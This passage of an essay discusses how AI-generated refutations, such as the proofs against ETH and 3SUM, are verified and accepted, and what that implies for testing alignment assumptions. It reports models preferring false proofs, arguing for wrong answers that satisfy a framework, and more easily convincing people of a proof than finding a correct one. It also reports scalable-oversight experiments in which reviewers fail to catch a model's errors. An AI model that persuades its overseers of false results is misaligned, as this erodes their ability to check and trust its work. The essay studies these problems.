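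Suppose a model told to attack an argument finds a convincing objection to 90 per cent of flawed arguments, but also to 80 per cent of sound ones. If you thought an argument had a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, a convincing objection from this model should raise your estimate only to 53 per cent. Asking for an assessment instead of an attack doesn't avoid the problem. If the model approves of an argument because it has read a thousand pages by people who accept it, counting its approval as a separate opinion is the double-counting that Herd described.

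Other models are not reliable judges of such arguments either. When Petrov and colleagues had a model choose the best of its own four answers, it often preferred a false proof to an answer that pointed out the mistake. According to *Less Is More* (2026), a model given a structured framework for algebra problems wrote plausible arguments that met the framework's criteria and then answered "true", even when a small counterexample existed. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Convincing them should be easier still with an argument in ordinary language, which has no formal steps to check.

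One partial test is to give a model the same argument twice, saying once that most experts accept it and once that most reject it. If the model's verdict changes, it depends on the stated opinion and is weak evidence about the argument. Even if the verdict stays the same, the model may be repeating what it learned in training.

Planting flaws in conceptual arguments, as one can with theorems, would be more informative. For example, a model could assess two versions of the coherence argument, one that states the assumption of complete preferences and one that relies on it without stating it. The score would be how often the model objected to the second version for the right reason, and how often it made the same objection to the first. Apparently nobody has built a set of alignment arguments like this. It would need arguments whose flaws experts already agree on, and a model may well have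 read about those flaws during training.

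## How a refutation gets checked and heard

A correct refutation has no effect on a field until people believe it. Premise 6 of the argument for using AI systems was that others can check what the systems find, and that the field will change course when a refutation holds up. Theoretical computer scientists faced this problem in October 2026, when they had to decide within days whether to give up the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

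### From an unreadable proof to an accepted one

许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* ("OpenAI used AI to refute a hypothesis that had supported computer science for nearly 30 years"), reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding, verifying and publishing its proof. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a secrecy agreement. Impagliazzo said the first version of the proof was completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before the public release.

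The two people who had proposed the hypothesis had as much reason as almost anyone to look for a mistake. They had signed nothing, so they could criticise the work in public, as Impagliazzo did.

OpenAI also released a version in Lean, but people still had to check that its definitions meant what they should. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this involved checking whether the formal statement describes ordinary 3-SAT, whether it measures running time in the usual way, and whether others can rebuild the proof without extra assumptions. Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's.

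The exponent in the Lean version is about n(log log n)²/√log n, whereas the paper has only one factor of log log n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the Lean bound would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than 2^65,536 variables. This weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH, because ETH is about what happens as n grows without limit.

Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he hadn't verified the proof, but it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". By then Anthropic had published its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already noticed another consequence, a faster way to simulate machines that are allowed to guess.

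Not all of this evidence is independent, because a follow-up proof can repeat a mistake in the original, as several papers did with the sign error in the proof about Adam. Simplifying a proof is still a better check than reading it, because you have to understand most of the steps. Anthropic's proof was more independent, since its model had found the core of the proof before OpenAI's announcement.

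The team plans to set up a working group to write a fully readable proof, then hold a review meeting online by the end of 2026 and another in person in 2027. Researchers accepted the result within days but expect to need months to understand it.

Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that this was part of a new publishing plan, under which OpenAI hands results to experts it calls "shepherds". The company had been much less careful on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined that release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. Only 42 per cent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this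 level. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind to check.

### Who sees the proof first

Anthropic showed its model's refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams before anyone else in the field. A week after the two posted their write-up, Vassilevska Williams wrote that this early access had made some people sad and angry. She thought she and Alman were among those who could have done the job, which needed expertise in both conditional lower bounds and matrix multiplication, but she accepted that someone else might have done it better.

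The model's proof needed substantial work because it reinvented known results, used unnecessary algebra, omitted many citations and gave only an algorithm that relies on random choices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams fixed all of this and strengthened the theorem. They also said on their first page that they hadn't come up with the proof. Still, because they had early access, their names were on the paper that everyone would cite. Vassilevska Williams encouraged others to write their own explanations, and became reluctant to submit their paper to a leading conference because the community was so divided about credit.

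Some selection is hard to avoid, because sending a raw proof to everyone would waste people's time. It does limited harm in mathematics, where anyone can check the proof once it is public. It could do more harm in alignment, where a company might choose who sees evidence about its own models and outsiders might be unable to repeat the experiment. To reduce the company's influence, a professional society could keep a list of qualified volunteers and draw reviewers from it at random. A simpler way is to let the first expert recruit the others, as OpenAI did with Williams.

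### When people check an AI's answer

Human review helps only if the reviewers can tell when the AI is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each choice was correct, then read an answer by GPT-4, a model from 2023 that they knew was usually but not always right. After revising their estimates, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

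GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. The participants were right 74 per cent of the time without its suggestions and 73 per cent with them, so they could have done just as well by accepting all its answers. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

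A small increase in confidence would have been reasonable. If you are 75 per cent sure of an answer, and your research would expose a wrong answer one time in five, then finding nothing wrong should make you 79 per cent sure. Rising confidence in wrong answers is therefore weaker evidence of confirmation bias than Recchia and colleagues imply. But the participant who found nothing thought about answering with 100 per cent confidence, and 20 minutes of reading about an unfamiliar subject can't justify that.

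For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged on average only 39 per cent of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In a preliminary experiment with an older model, people who read arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who didn't and 75 per cent for the model alone.

A more encouraging 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. This suggests that people answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer, although they may also have talked longer about harder questions. People who rely on the model this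 way won't catch its mistakes about things they don't know.

Experts checking a refutation in their own field should do better than these participants, but they have beliefs about the claim as well as about the AI. A reviewer who trusts the model may accept its refutation too easily, while one who believes the claim may keep looking for faults until they find one. Researchers could measure both errors by giving reviewers a mix of sound refutations and ones with planted mistakes, without saying which a model had written.

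### A public register of assumptions

Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems shows how useful a good list can be. Bloom started it in early 2023 to track which problems had been solved, and chose the most sensible version when Erdős had been unclear. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people had found old solutions. Bloom then let visitors comment. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service, posted progress on one problem, and Terence Tao replied that the argument had a flaw. After they discussed it, Tao agreed that van Doorn was right.

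AI companies soon began using the site as a benchmark because nobody had collected so many of the problems in one place before. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library states open problems in Lean, so that a computer can check any proposed solution.

A similar register for alignment would list the assumptions that research relies on and what would refute them. In 2024, an entry about sparse autoencoders might have looked like this:

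- Claim: a high interpretability score shows that an autoencoder has found concepts the language model learned.
- Relied on by: papers that use the score to show that autoencoders work.
- Refuted if: autoencoders score about as well on random networks of the same size.
- Searches so far: one test on a one-layer model in 2023, which favoured the claim. No tests on large language models.

Anyone reading the last line could have seen that the claim needed another test. Ideally, people who believe a claim would write its refutation condition before anyone starts searching. Then they couldn't easily say afterwards that they had meant something else, and a critic couldn't drop an inconvenient condition. Suvrit Sra's rules for his collection of counterexamples also forbid dropping such conditions.

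Supporters might refuse to commit to a condition, or choose one that could never be met. Someone also has to keep the entries accurate. Bloom's site still listed one problem as open decades after Erdős had solved it, and alignment claims change much more often than mathematical ones. The hardest gap to fix would be the assumptions nobody thinks to list, which were adamShimi's main worry.

### Rewards for refuting things

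In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. Researchers could then publish a careful challenge to an earlier paper without presenting it as a new method. A dramatic refutation may not need such a track, since the refutation of the Adam optimizer's convergence proof won a best-paper award in 2018. The track would matter more for routine work, such as repeating an old control experiment on a larger model. It could also accept searches that found nothing, if the researchers had measured how reliably they could detect planted claims.

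The main difficulty is finding referees. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes reviewing in computer science as compulsory, hard and unpaid, and says that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. AI agents could also produce plausible critiques of thousands of papers, far more than anyone could referee. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow expected that proof assistants would let referees spend less time checking proofs and more time judging whether they deserve publication. That would help with mathematical refutations, but a proof assistant such as Lean can't check whether someone trained an autoencoder properly. A separate track for refutations might also come to have lower status, and ambitious researchers would then avoid it.

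Prizes are another way to reward refutation, especially if they pay the same for either answer. Erdős offered from $10 to thousands of dollars for solutions to his problems, and a foundation in Iowa has promised to keep paying. An AI search now costs about as much as these prizes. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. That is little compared with the salaries of researchers whose work depends on a false assumption.

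The sponsor has to decide what counts as an answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems. For most of them, if a counterexample exploits a special case and the problem survives a small reformulation, the institute can pay a smaller prize and keep the large one on offer. For empirical claims, a sponsor could pay for a search that found nothing, provided the searchers had first shown that they would probably find a real counterexample if one existed.

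Alignment has had at least one prize for changing minds in either direction. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly raise or lower its estimates of the risks from AI. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed less than two months later, so the prize was never properly tested. Its obvious weakness was that the people whose beliefs were in question would help decide whether an argument had changed them.

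### Agreeing on the test in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. For example, Elliott Thornley and John Wentworth disagree about whether training tends to give AI systems complete preferences. They could agree on a training environment, a way to detect preferential gaps, and how many gaps should remain if Thornley is right. They would also have to agree on the definitions that made the coherence argument hard to test.

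The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with people worried about AI catastrophe and people sceptical of it. It reported in 2024 that the two groups' estimates had barely moved closer after weeks of reading and discussion, although they had learned more about why they disagreed. The method may be better at producing a fair test than at changing minds. It also needs someone on each side, which is difficult when a whole field shares a belief. A model told to attack the claim could argue the missing side.

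Researchers can also record predictions on their own. Recchia and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance about how GPT-4's suggestions would improve participants' judgement, and the results supported none of them. They had calculated that 106 participants would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48, so their null result lowers the odds of an improvement that large by a factor of nearly ten.

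Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the suggestions did worse on all three measures, but this difference didn't appear among the 39 people in the second wave. Recchia and colleagues had committed in their registration to analysing everyone together, so they reported the first-wave difference only as an exploratory finding, not as evidence that AI help backfires.

Before an AI checks a list of alignment claims, researchers could likewise write down how likely they think each one is to be false. Comparing many such predictions with the results would help show whether the field is overconfident. The exercise is worthless if the predictions are vague, or if people record dozens and later mention only those that came true.

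### Is AI safety research too insular?

These practices work best when some of the people involved don't already share the belief. Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that safety research has too few people like that. Much of the money comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The largest of these donors may be Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Many researchers live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and publish on the forum LessWrong instead of in journals.

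David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They worry that a small group of authors who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

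People in the field reply that the wait is too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even fast conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI points out that people have usually seen the important papers online before the conference. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, defends working with people you know because you don't have to spend time vetting them. Transformer itself grants that the forums have quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in journals.

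Two of the earlier cases support these replies. Thornley published a critique of the coherence argument online, and people who disagreed engaged with it in detail. Researchers who had helped develop sparse autoencoders reported the method's failures. But Thornley's critique took about fifteen years to appear, although philosophers elsewhere already knew about incomplete preferences. Transformer lists the belief that AIs will be rational agents among the unsubstantiated claims that LessWrong endorsed. Fast discussion helps people weigh an objection once someone has raised it, but a small group may have no one who would raise it. Paying a few decision theorists to attack the coherence argument in 2010 would have cost very little.

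### Refutations that nobody reads

AI systems could easily produce more refutations than a field can absorb. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people with little mathematical training now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read". Experts can also struggle to understand AI-generated mathematics. Landymore reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (2026) that mathematicians were still trying to understand OpenAI's nearly incomprehensible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

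In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. That process depends on limited human attention, so hundreds of unread proofs make the good ones harder to find. On this view, posting a result does not by itself submit it to the community.

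In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, made a related objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them had only ever been a proxy for understanding, and that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Brune and van Erven (2026) build on similar ideas from Tao in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands. They argue that journals, careers and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, and that now proofs are abundant, mathematicians should put more work into explaining results and exploring what follows from them.

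In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) agrees that human understanding should remain central, partly because people who understood the new ideas could do much more with them. But he rejects a complaint by a group called the Association for Human Mathematics that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. He imagines G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove his strange identities.

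The medallists' objection applies differently to alignment, where a refutation can be useful before anyone fully understands it. But people won't abandon a safety measure because of a 200-page argument that none of them has read. So whoever runs a search should shorten and explain a refutation before announcing it, and should report short ones first. Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a few minutes, whereas the ETH proof needed some of the leading experts in the field just to make it readable.

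Another problem is that the companies with the strongest models have an interest in some of the claims those models might test. OpenAI lost nothing when ETH turned out to be false, but it could lose a great deal if a model refuted an assumption behind the safety of its own products. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely review research before publication, and that most of their comments are about how it will look. The employee said this affects which projects people take on, because nobody wants to spend months on work they can't publish. Another former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

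These are anonymous accounts of one company, and Google DeepMind did publish its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. Outsiders don't always need the strongest model. Vassilevska Williams got two public models to refute the 3SUM hypothesis once they had her student's notes. If a test requires a company's unreleased models or internal data, the company could give outside researchers access on the terms OpenAI gave the ETH reviewers, who were free to criticize the work publicly.
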